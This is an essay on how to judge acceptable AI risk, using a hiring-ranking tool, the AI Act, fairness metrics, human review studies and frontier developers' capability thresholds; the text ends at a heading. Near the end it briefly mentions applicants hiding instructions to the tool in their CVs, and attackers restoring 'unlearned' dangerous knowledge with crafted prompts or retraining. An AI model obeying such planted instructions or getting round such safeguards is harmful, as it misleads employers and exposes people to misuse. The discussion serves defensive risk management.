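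"As low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from British health and safety law of 1974 and weights the comparison of costs and benefits towards safety. It usually sets two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, whatever it would cost to reduce. If the risk is below the lower limit, the company need do nothing more. Between the two, the company has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next measure would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. For a member of the public near a British nuclear plant, these limits are a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in a million annual chance of death from any one plant.

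The ranking tool's 3% falls between the limits of 5% and 0.5% for each group. The CV reader costs three times as much as it is worth, and the monthly labelling costs 40 times as much. If the company treats ten times as grossly disproportionate, it must buy the CV reader but not the labelling. ALARP does not set this figure. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, note that some risk managers require a greater disproportion to justify omitting a measure when the risk is greater. Critics find ALARP vague and blame it for excessive caution.

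The strictest rule is to reduce risk "as far as possible", whatever the cost. The company would have to buy both measures and then look for more. Taken literally, the rule would make the company withdraw the tool, because an unused tool can't rank any applicant too low. Recruiters would then go back to assessing applicants themselves, and they make more mistakes than the tool does.

| Rule | Better CV reader | Monthly labelling | Value judgement |
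|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 3.5% per group | Not required | Not required | The number, and whom it covers |
| No worse than recruiters | Not required | Not required | The baseline, and whether one group's gain offsets another's loss |
| Cost-benefit | Not required | Not required | €200 per error |
| ALARP | Required | Not required | The two limits, the €200 and the factor of ten |
| As far as possible | Required | Required | Where "possible" ends |

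### The wording of the AI Act

The first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, used the strictest rule, which required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design and development. The European Parliament proposed a softer version in 2023, and the final Act adopted only part of it.

| | Draft (2021) | Parliament (2023) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
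| Reduction through design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
| Benefits of the system | Not mentioned | Providers weigh measures against them | Not mentioned |
| Experts and stakeholders | Not mentioned | Providers involve them when relevant | Only in the preamble |

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued for the Parliament's approach while the negotiations were still going on. Their main evidence comes from EU law on medical devices, which also requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible, but defines this as reducing them without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. For example, reducing the power of an electrosurgical unit until it no longer works would lower one risk but defeat the purpose of the device. The draft AI law used the same phrase without that definition.

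In 2010 the European Commission objected to the European version of ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, because it treated "as far as possible" much like "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The standards body then clarified that, in Europe, manufacturers had to reduce every risk as far as possible "without there being room for economic considerations". The organisations that certify devices complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk any more. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their economic reasoning in a separate document.

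Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that companies would still consider cost under the strict rule, but that the rule would encourage them to hide how they did so. A company can always add one more measure to reduce risk, so in practice it stops at the "state of the art", which tends to mean whatever good companies in the industry already do. They cite Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepts to keep up with OpenAI. If industry practice sets the standard, a commercial decision like Google's can lower it for every company.

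They prefer a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. It depends on how likely and severe the harm is, what precautions would cost, and how much they would reduce the activity's usefulness. The test can be stricter than "as far as possible". If a tool brings little benefit, a provider might have done everything it could to reduce the risk and still have no good reason to sell the tool.

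Fraser and Bello y Villarino themselves raise most of the serious objections to this approach. Reasonable people will weigh the four factors differently. Judges find this weighing hard, even though the constitution gives them the authority to do it. An engineer at the software company lacks that authority and works for a firm that profits from a lenient answer. A demand to reduce risk as far as possible at least signals that saving money is no excuse. To meet these objections, Fraser and Bello y Villarino would give safety more weight than cost, as ALARP does, and have regulators and affected people guide the decision.

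The argument that companies need a stopping point is convincing, because even under the strictest rule they have to stop reducing risk at some point. The evidence that a strict rule leads to concealment is weaker. It shows what some consultants recommended, but not how many manufacturers followed the advice or whether their devices became less safe.

The final wording doesn't settle how far a provider may consider cost, and legal scholars disagree about it. Some points suggest that cost doesn't count. The monthly labelling is technically feasible whatever it costs, and the legislators left out the Parliament's "reasonably" and its sentence on benefits. But they also deleted "as far as possible" and limited Article 9 to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate, and the European Commission's current text requires only "appropriate and targeted" measures. These changes would have little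 point if cost never counted. ALARP is a defensible compromise between the two readings, but the text sets no maximum ratio of a measure's cost to its benefit.

### What "objective criteria" can mean

Medical-device makers have long set their own criteria for acceptable risk. ISO 14971 requires top management to adopt a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the manufacturer must turn that policy into objective criteria. The standard leaves the acceptable levels to the manufacturer. One maker of infusion pumps might accept a serious overdose in one of every million infusions and a competitor only one in every ten million, and both could comply. A maker may still accept a risk that exceeds its criteria if it cannot practicably reduce the risk further and the medical benefits outweigh it.

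CEN-CENELEC's draft AI standard, which was open for comment in Germany until November 2026, follows this model closely. It has separate clauses on the policy behind the criteria, the criteria for each residual risk, and the criteria for the overall residual risk. Its annex on fundamental rights includes criteria for interference with those rights, and another annex covers the objective evidence used to set criteria.

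"Objective" could mean that different people who apply the criterion get the same answer. "The tool treats applicants fairly" fails this test. "In a random sample of 1,000 applications from each group, two recruiters working separately find that the tool ranked no more than 3.5% wrongly low" comes much closer. A company can make a criterion objective in this sense by drafting it carefully, but a limit of 20% would be just as objective as one of 3.5%.

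It could also mean that evidence supports the criterion. CEN-CENELEC define objective evidence as data supporting "the existence or verity of something". The company might have data showing that recruiters wrongly pass over 3.5% of applicants, but this supports a limit of 3.5% only if one already believes that matching recruiters is good enough. The same problem arises with the state of the art, which the draft tells providers to take into account and describes as what people generally accept as good technical practice. If every hiring tool on the market fails 4% of group B, a tool that does the same may count as good practice, whether or not that rate is acceptable.

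A third meaning is that the criterion does not depend on the provider's own interests. The company could come closer to this by setting the criterion before testing and asking outsiders to propose it. But no procedure makes a criterion objective in the sense of being correct regardless of what people value. A provider that meets the draft standard will have shown that it chose a clear limit and applied it consistently, but not that the limit was a good one.

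The comparison with medical devices also makes hiring tools look better than they are in one respect. A patient who takes on the risk of an infusion pump usually gets the benefit too, so the maker can ask whether the device is worth it for that person. With the ranking tool, the employer saves time while the applicant is harmed by the errors. Even if the tool's overall benefits outweigh its harms, the people it harms may get nothing in return.

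### How sure the company has to be

Each rule so far compares an estimate with a limit, as if the estimate were certain. When evidence is incomplete, someone also has to decide how much is enough. Philosophers call the chance of reaching a wrong conclusion from incomplete evidence "inductive risk".

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices made earlier in a study, such as how to classify an unclear tissue sample.

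*Managing value-laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* (Elliott, 2019) illustrates the point with the climate scientist James Hansen, who told the US Congress in June 1988, with "a high degree of confidence", that the greenhouse effect was already warming the planet. Many colleagues were not yet willing to say so. In Elliott's account, they disagreed about how much evidence such a statement needed. Hansen thought the possible effects of climate change were too serious to keep waiting, while one critic feared that ten years without further warming could derail policy.

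The company can work out how sure it needs to be. Let *p* be the probability that an update makes the ranking tool discriminate against group B. If the company withholds the update and the update was in fact harmless, the needless restriction costs *Ca*. If the company releases it and it does discriminate, the missed harm costs *Cm*. A correct decision costs nothing. On average, withholding costs (1 − *p*) × *Ca* and releasing costs *p* × *Cm*, so withholding is better when

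*p* × *Cm* > (1 − *p*) × *Ca*

Adding *p* × *Ca* to both sides gives *p* × (*Ca* + *Cm*) > *Ca*, and therefore

*p* > *Ca* ÷ (*Ca* + *Cm*)

Suppose a company estimates a 5% probability that an update will discriminate. If a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold for withholding the update is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, and the company should release it. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%, and the company should withhold it. The decision changes at 19 times, where the threshold is 5%. Two managers who accept the same 5% estimate can therefore reach opposite decisions, without either making a mistake, because they weigh the two errors differently.

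The formula assumes that the company has only two options and cares only about average cost, but it can often test further too. In the case with the factor of 99, withholding costs 0.95 *Ca* on average, so a test that settled the question for certain would be worth up to that amount. Someone who especially wants to avoid rare disasters might withhold the update at a lower probability than the formula gives.

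Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do. One reason is that several decisions may depend on the same finding. The software company might reasonably try the update with one employer, where a mistake would affect few people, and withhold it from the rest. If the assessor had rounded 5% up to 10% out of caution, both decisions would be based on an inflated figure.

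Rudner had anticipated this answer. An assessor who says that the probability is 5% is still making a claim on incomplete evidence, and has to decide when the evidence for it is good enough. Choices about the data create a similar problem. If reviewers check 1,000 applications from group B and find 30 clear errors and 10 borderline ones, the error rate is 3% without the borderline cases, which is below the company's limit of 3.5%, and 4% with them, which is above it. Jeffrey's defenders can say that the assessor should report both figures. That works for one such choice, but ten choices with two options each give 1,024 versions of the result.

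Jeffrey's advice is still sound for the largest value judgement, how much worse a missed harm is than a needless restriction. An assessor has no special authority to decide that and can easily leave it to someone else, but the small choices made within the estimate are much harder to hand over.

Some scientists still want a firmer boundary. Pelley (2014), in *Science and Policy*, reports on a dispute over EU policy on endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. More than 70 researchers answered an editorial by 18 others, and some called for a clearer separation of science from policy. But even defining these chemicals involved a choice. Elliott explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency counted any outside substance that interferes with hormones, while the EU and the World Health Organization counted only those that harm health as a result. Values need not corrupt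 the evidence, however. Elliott and Resnik (2014), in *Transparency of Values in Science*, agree with a critic that the evidence stays the same from one setting to another, but say that the evidence required for a decision changes. In the formula, *Ca* and *Cm* move the threshold but should not move *p*.

Elliott proposes three principles for managing value judgements openly. First, assessors should be transparent about their data, methods and assumptions, so that others can see where a different choice might have changed the result. Second, their choices should represent broad social and ethical priorities. US and EU procedures for industrial chemicals, for instance, tend to overestimate risk by design because public health takes priority. Third, assessors should engage with people with a stake in the outcome.

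Elliott acknowledges that nobody can disclose every judgement, and that disclosure doesn't always show how the result would have changed. If the company never collected data on career breaks, for example, a critic would need a new study to examine them. People also disagree about social priorities and cannot realistically debate every technical detail. A workable approach for the ranking tool would be to publish the few choices that could change the decision, such as how to treat borderline cases, with the result under each option.

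### Adding up unlike risks

Article 9 also covers the overall residual risk, which may be unacceptable even if each individual residual risk is acceptable. If ten independent hazards each have a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6%.

A company can get around a limit on each risk by dividing its risks finely. Say it accepts any fault that affects no more than 2% of applicants. Misread layouts affect 1.5% and unfairly penalised career breaks affect another 1.5%, so both pass. If the company listed them as one risk, "qualified people ranked too low", they would affect 3% and fail. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend stricter limits when each limit covers fewer scenarios. US rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of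 100 in a million for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits.

Adding the risks is easy there because all three hazards injure or kill people. The ranking tool's risks are less alike. Suppose the company could reduce the errors in group B from 160 to 120 a year by storing each applicant's group membership and using it to detect bias. The stored records would have a 0.5% chance a year of leaking, and a leak would expose all 4,000 people in group B, for an average of 20 exposures a year. Storing the records would therefore prevent 40 wrongly low ranks a year and add 20 exposures, which reduces the total harm if an exposure is less than twice as bad as a wrongly low rank. Someone whose disability becomes public might well consider it more than twice as bad.

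The company could instead set a separate limit for each kind of harm, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. It then doesn't have to decide how many missed interviews are as bad as a given loss of privacy, and the approach suits rights that nobody should trade away. But the company still has to choose the limits, and it may have to reject a design that most applicants would prefer because it narrowly exceeds one of them.

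Neither method shows who bears the harm. In this example, group B bears all the added privacy risk, and some of its members could suffer both harms. The company would therefore do better to assess the overall risk for each group as well as for all applicants, and to explain in words any comparison it cannot justify numerically.

### Who takes part in the choice

Under the AI Act, the provider makes most of these choices. The Act's preamble says that providers should involve experts and outside stakeholders when relevant, but Article 9 doesn't require it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that standards bodies can fill this gap, because their members come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights. Civil society groups often lack the money, eligibility or influence to take part. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness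 Newsletter* (2026) describes the draft AI standard as explicitly considering the needs of vulnerable people, but a company can consider those needs without consulting the people themselves.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk limits for frontier AI, because setting them involves questions such as how much to value future generations. A regulator can also consult the public, as the US nuclear regulator did when it set its safety goals. But a single limit for all AI hiring tools, for example, would suit some jobs badly, so even an active regulator would leave providers some discretion.

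Ordinary people can weigh such risks. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 488 people in Germany about AI that gives legal advice or settles legal disputes. The participants named many kinds of risks and benefits and reasoned about the trade-offs between them. Kieslich and colleagues argue that experts tend to miss the experience of the people affected, and cite earlier research in which people who knew more about AI tended to underestimate its risks. The survey does not show that public input leads to better decisions, and a national sample may include few people who have faced the system in question.

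For the ranking tool, the company could ask applicants from both groups how much worse or better it is to lose one interview than to have private data exposed, and whether errors matter more when they affect a disadvantaged group. It should ask before it knows which answer would favour its product. Applicants have less to contribute on how to fit a statistical model.

Letting applicants take part in the decision does not settle whose interests should prevail. If all 10,000 voted for the setting better for their own group, the 6,000 from group A would choose the low-error setting, which cuts their error rate from 3% to 1.7%. They would outvote the 4,000 from group B, whose rate would rise from 3% to 4%. Discrimination law exists partly to keep majorities from making that choice. The company should therefore treat applicants' answers as evidence about how bad the harms are, and leave the limits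 on unequal treatment to the law.

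## Choosing measures to reduce risk

Suppose the company finds that the ranking tool gives low scores to people with long career breaks, which are more common in group B, and cannot accept this risk. The company could rebuild the tool so that breaks no longer affect the score, have the tool send every application with a long break to a recruiter, or warn employers about the problem.

### Design first, warnings last

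Both Guide 51 and Article 9 put such measures in a fixed order: safer design, then protective measures, then information and training. Ziosi and colleagues explain that design comes first because a feature built into a product is likely to keep working, while a guard can fail or be bypassed and users may not follow instructions. For the ranking tool, a score that ignores career breaks protects every applicant, whereas sending applications to a recruiter helps only if the recruiter reads them properly, and a warning helps only if someone remembers it.

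The order is less reliable for general-purpose models. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data resembles safer design, because the model never learns the material, but Ziosi and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better against complex scientific knowledge than against simpler tendencies such as toxic language. A developer therefore can't assume that the earliest measure is the most effective.

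Article 9 requires design measures as far as "technically feasible", which calls for judgement. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring model built for an experiment. The team first tried bias-reduction software, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time. They then removed both from the model's data, which reduced its accuracy from 91.3% to 84.5% and nearly doubled its errors. They had data on only 528 people, and a team with more data might have kept the accuracy. A provider in this position has to decide whether "feasible" means feasible for its own engineers or for the best in the field, and how much accuracy a design can lose before the product is no longer workable.

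The harder question about a protective measure is usually whether its burden is proportionate to the risk. Having a second recruiter spend five minutes on each of the 10,000 applications would take about 830 hours a year. Checking a random 150 would take 12.5 hours. The sample may be enough to reveal a widespread fault, but it doesn't protect wrongly ranked applicants outside it. The proportionate choice depends on whether the company aims to find faults in the tool or to protect each applicant, and on how much weight it gives to hours that its customers will pay for.

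### A design choice that no test can settle

Safer design also needs a goal, and reasonable goals can conflict. A simplified version of the tool either picks an applicant for interview or doesn't. Half of the applicants in group A are qualified (3,000 of 6,000), and a quarter of those in group B are (1,000 of 4,000). In both groups, the tool picks 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

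The tool picks 2,400 qualified and 600 unqualified people from group A, so 80% of its picks are qualified. It picks 800 qualified and 600 unqualified people from group B, so only 57% are. Although the tool treats equally qualified people alike, its picks from group B are less likely to be qualified, and only 35% of that group get an interview, compared with 50% of group A.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why better engineering of the cut-off can't remove this conflict. Four quantities describe the tool's results for a group:

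- *p* is the share of the group that is qualified.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of qualified people whom the tool picks.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of unqualified people whom it picks.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of its picks who are qualified.

In a group of *n* people, the tool picks TPR × *p* × *n* qualified people and FPR × (1 − *p*) × *n* unqualified people. The ratio of unqualified to qualified picks is also (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV, so

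(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV = [FPR × (1 − *p*)] ÷ [TPR × *p*]

Multiplying both sides by TPR × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The first factor is 1 for group A and one-third for group B. If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, FPR must be three times as high in group A as in group B. If both are 80%, for example, the tool picks 20% of the unqualified people in group A and 6.7% of those in group B. The tool can have the same PPV and the same error rates in both groups only if the groups have the same share of qualified people, or if it never picks anyone unqualified.

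In practice, the company would make the picks from group B more reliable by requiring a higher score from that group, which would also exclude some qualified people. The table compares plausible results of three cut-offs for group B with the results for group A.

| Setting | People picked | Picks who are qualified | Qualified people picked | Unqualified people picked | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
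| Group A | 3,000 | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Group B, same error rates as A | 1,400 | 57% | 80% | 20% | 35% |
| Group B, picks as reliable as A's | 750 | 80% | 60% | 5% | 19% |
| Group B, same selection rate as A | 2,000 | 46% | 92% | 36% | 50% |

Each criterion rests on a different value. The case for equal error rates is that people with the same qualifications deserve the same chance, whatever their group. Equally reliable picks help the employer, who can trust recommendations equally for everyone, and give recruiters no reason to discount picks from group B. The case for equal selection rates is that the groups should share opportunities in proportion to their size, perhaps because past disadvantage explains why fewer people in group B are qualified. More testing would make the percentages more exact but would not settle which criterion to use. The law may limit the choice, since using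 a separate cut-off for each group can itself be discrimination.

Chouldechova was writing about a real dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica had studied COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal PPV and TPR, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

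Deciding who counts as "qualified" also takes judgement. Gaudeul and colleagues counted the top 30% of scorers on an arithmetic task as good hires, and a different cut-off would have changed who qualified. At the ranking tool's company, the label might come from managers' ratings of past employees. Suppose the managers underrated group B, and 320 of the 600 "unqualified" people the tool picked from that group were in fact qualified. Then 1,120 of the 1,400 picks, or 80%, were qualified, the same share as in group A. The gap in reliability would disappear, but the error rates would no longer be equal. The company should therefore examine its label before it argues about criteria.

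### Warnings that only move the risk

Information and training come last in the order, but they are often the cheapest measures for a provider. Article 9(5) of the European Commission's text requires the provider to consider the knowledge, experience and training it can expect of the deployer, and the likely context of use. Suppose the company warns employers that the tool "may undervalue applicants with career breaks". A large employer with its own analysts could check for this, but a manager who hires two people a year could not, and a recruiter with 18 seconds for each application would not have time.

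A warning reduces risk only if its readers know what to do and have the time, authority and incentive to do it. Otherwise the applicant is no safer, and the company has only moved the responsibility to the employer. The warning may also shift work to employers and increase the total. If a fix would take the company 200 hours, but a warning would make 50 employers spend ten hours each, the warning would take 500 hours overall.

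*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes a similar danger in involving a person in the decision. That person can become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures of a system they could not understand. The danger is greatest if the person was never likely to catch the failures.

### How well human review works

Many companies and laws rely on human review of AI recommendations as a protective measure. Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks. Recent experiments suggest that a provider should not assume human review works.

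In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States screened CVs for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two qualified candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. The researchers had checked that the four qualified candidates' CVs were similar in quality, and they used simulated AI recommendations to control the bias.

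For high-status jobs, participants who saw no recommendations favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, modelled on that of real language models, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. The recommendations influenced even participants who called them poor. Taking a test of unconscious bias first shifted some choices by about 13 percentage points, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant.

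The design probably makes reviewers look worse than they would in some real cases. The candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and they could not choose equal numbers from each group without taking the unqualified candidate. The experiment shows that reviewers did not notice or correct a pattern of bias, but not that they would reject a clearly better candidate.

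Gaudeul and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told participants with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

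That warning had little apparent effect, since participants followed the generic model as much as the fair one. Without AI they had somewhat favoured women, but with the generic model they discriminated against women. Participants often overrode the AI. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But their overrides did not remove its bias. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's own summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

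Evidence from a working recruitment service is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines 58,765 candidate searches at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. It divides women's chance of selection by men's, so 1 means parity. For jobs where recruiters looked at the AI's recommendations, contacting the top candidates automatically would have given a ratio of 0.71. Among the recommended candidates whom recruiters chose to contact, the ratio was 0.79, so review closed a little over a quarter of the gap to parity. Once these recruiters had added candidates from their own searches, the ratio was 0.85, compared with 0.81 for recruiters who skipped the recommendations.

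Jobindex's recruiters decided when to use the AI's recommendations, partly by industry and difficulty. Because jobs were not assigned at random, the AI may not explain the difference between 0.81 and 0.85. The ratio also compares the contacted candidates with everyone in the database, rather than only those who were qualified. Still, these recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per job, with names and photos hidden, and their choices were more balanced at the stages that involved more scrutiny. Giving reviewers time and the freedom to look beyond the AI's list may matter more than simply having a reviewer.

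Two other studies suggest why review can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when corrections took extra effort. An employer who makes recruiters justify every departure from the ranking would probably get fewer corrections. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions the AI got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong.

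The software company can measure the effect of review before relying on it. In a trial, it could place 20 clearly qualified fictional applicants near the bottom of the rankings and count how many the recruiters pick out. If they pick out six, review catches about 30% of such errors, and the number of wrongly low rankings in group B would fall from 120 to about 84 a year. With only 20 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 54%, so a larger trial would be worth running.

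### Safeguards that create new risks

A safeguard can cause harm by being too strict. Suppose ten of the 10,000 applicants hide instructions to the tool in their CVs. A filter that catches nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 100 innocent people, perhaps including security specialists whose CVs describe this trick. Rejecting everyone flagged would do more harm than the original problem, but sending the 109 CVs to a recruiter might be reasonable. Ziosi and colleagues note that blocking too little and blocking too much are both hard to avoid with frontier AI because its uses and capabilities change.

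Other safeguards make harm harder to detect. In 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account. When Kaya and Bogers later tested for gender bias, they had to infer gender from first names. They could predict it for 94.5% of people, with very few mistakes, but nobody can infer most disabilities from a name.

A safeguard may also remove a benefit. *Better Together* (2025) reports two experiments in which finalists selected using information from AI interviews passed employers' final interviews about 20 percentage points more often than those selected through CV screening. An employer who gave up AI interviews for fear of bias could lose that advantage, and some good applicants with weak CVs could be passed over. But people judged the final interviews, so part of the advantage may reflect the interviewers' preferences.

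### When to stop

The company also needs a rule for when to stop looking for further measures. Under Article 9, the provider itself decides when to stop, by judging whether the residual risk is acceptable and whether it is feasible to reduce the risk further through design.

When evidence is weak, a company can easily settle on a measure too early. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers can suppress dangerous knowledge in a model by "unlearning", but that attackers can often restore it with carefully written prompts or further training. One public competition collected over 60,000 successful attacks on recent commercial models. A measure may therefore pass its test and still fail against people trying to defeat it. Ziosi and colleagues also note that documentation does not reduce risk directly, so a company should not assume that more documentation by itself makes a product safer.

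US discrimination law raises the stopping problem in a precise form. It can hold a firm liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory way of meeting the same business need. Training the same kind of model again with different random choices can produce one that is equally accurate but less discriminatory, so a firm could go on searching forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that it stop when the expected benefit of one more model no longer exceeds the cost:

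*b* × expected reduction in disparity ≤ *c*

Here *c* is the cost of training another model and *b* is the value of reducing the disparity by one unit. If training costs €500 and the software company values each percentage point at €10,000, it stops when it expects another attempt to reduce the disparity by no more than 0.05 points. If it values each point at €50,000, it continues until the expected reduction falls to 0.01 points.

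The firm doesn't know the expected gain, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit on it that holds with high probability. The firm could show this limit to a court. In their tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. But the firm chooses *b*, and the law gives no clear figure for it. The US housing department said in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", and in 2023 that some extra cost does not rule out an alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) argue in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition is adequate and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

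The calculation also covers only one way of searching, which is retraining. Hays and colleagues suggest that a firm that has exhausted retraining could turn to other parts of the process. If the software company has trained its tool 60 times on the same CVs, it may have good evidence that training it again is pointless, but it still has to decide whether to collect better data.

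## How frontier AI developers decide whether to release a model

Developers of frontier AI usually decide whether to release a model by asking whether it has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Unlike the company behind the ranking tool, they rarely compare an estimated risk with a limit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework based on capability thresholds in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research centre GovAI, counts 11 companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

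### From a written threshold to a release

The process starts with a written definition. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background but doesn't quantify "significantly".

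The developer then needs tests relevant to the definition. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps towards a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The developer measures how much the model raises the novices' success rate.

Next, someone has to infer from the results whether the model has reached the threshold. Suppose five of 20 novices succeed without the model, and nine of another 20 succeed with it. The success rate is 1.8 times as high with the model (45% compared with 25%). But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 times, a slight hindrance, to more than four times. Even a precise figure would need interpreting, because the simulation leaves out the real pathogen and the police, and a better-written prompt might have drawn more useful help from the model.

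If the developer decides that the model has reached the threshold, it applies stronger safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses automated filters to block dangerous requests, exempts trusted users from the filters, rewards people who report ways around them, and protects the model against theft.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force from May 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether to release a model. The company could release it if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if the stronger safeguards were in place. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. In both cases, the people who make the final decision run a business with a commercial interest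 in releasing the model.

### Ability as a stand-in for risk

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, but risk also depends on who uses the model, how often, and what prevents misuse. Suppose a model doubles a novice's chance of carrying out an attack, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. If ten people try each year, the model adds an average of one attack every 1,000 years. If 1,000 people try each year, it adds one every ten years. A test of the model's capability would give the same result in both cases.

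Koessler and colleagues accept this weakness because the alternatives are worse for now. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to danger, so they would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The AI Act similarly presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risk. Estimates of risk measure what matters more directly, but they are still too unreliable to be the basis for a release decision.

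They therefore recommend working backwards from the level of risk a developer decides is acceptable. The developer then models how capabilities could lead to harm, to find the capability level at which the risk would become too high. If a developer would accept at most one extra attack in 1,000 years and expects 100 people a year to attempt one, the model may raise each person's chance of success by at most 1 in 100,000. The developer would set its capability threshold there and base its release decisions mainly on that threshold. The number of attempts is a guess, and if it were ten times higher, the permitted increase would be ten times smaller. A threshold set without this calculation rests on the same kind of guess, but nobody outside the company can see it.

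### Thresholds that nobody could rule out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stronger safeguards in place, without having decided that the model needed them. In one trial reported in the model's system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's tests), participants drafted plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had reached the threshold at which these safeguards are required, but it could not rule this out for Opus 4.

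OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and operate a computer. It treated the system as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system met the threshold of meaningfully helping a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it made the same decision about GPT-5.3-Codex's cybersecurity capability. Google DeepMind's tests include an alert level set below each threshold as a precaution. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

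The precaution makes sense when missing a danger would be far worse than applying needless safeguards. If it would be 999 times as bad, then by the formula used earlier for the ranking tool's update, safeguards are warranted once the probability of danger exceeds 0.1%, and no trial with a few dozen participants could show that the probability is lower. But developers also need a standard for when they "cannot rule out" a danger. Nobody can rule out a small effect completely, so a developer that took the phrase literally would apply its strongest safeguards to every model. In practice, a developer's staff decide when a doubt is large enough to act on.

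Developers can also be cautious more easily when the safeguards are ready and they can still sell the product. All three companies could release their models with the extra protection. Having to withhold a model for a year would be a much harder test of their caution.

### When tests no longer settle it

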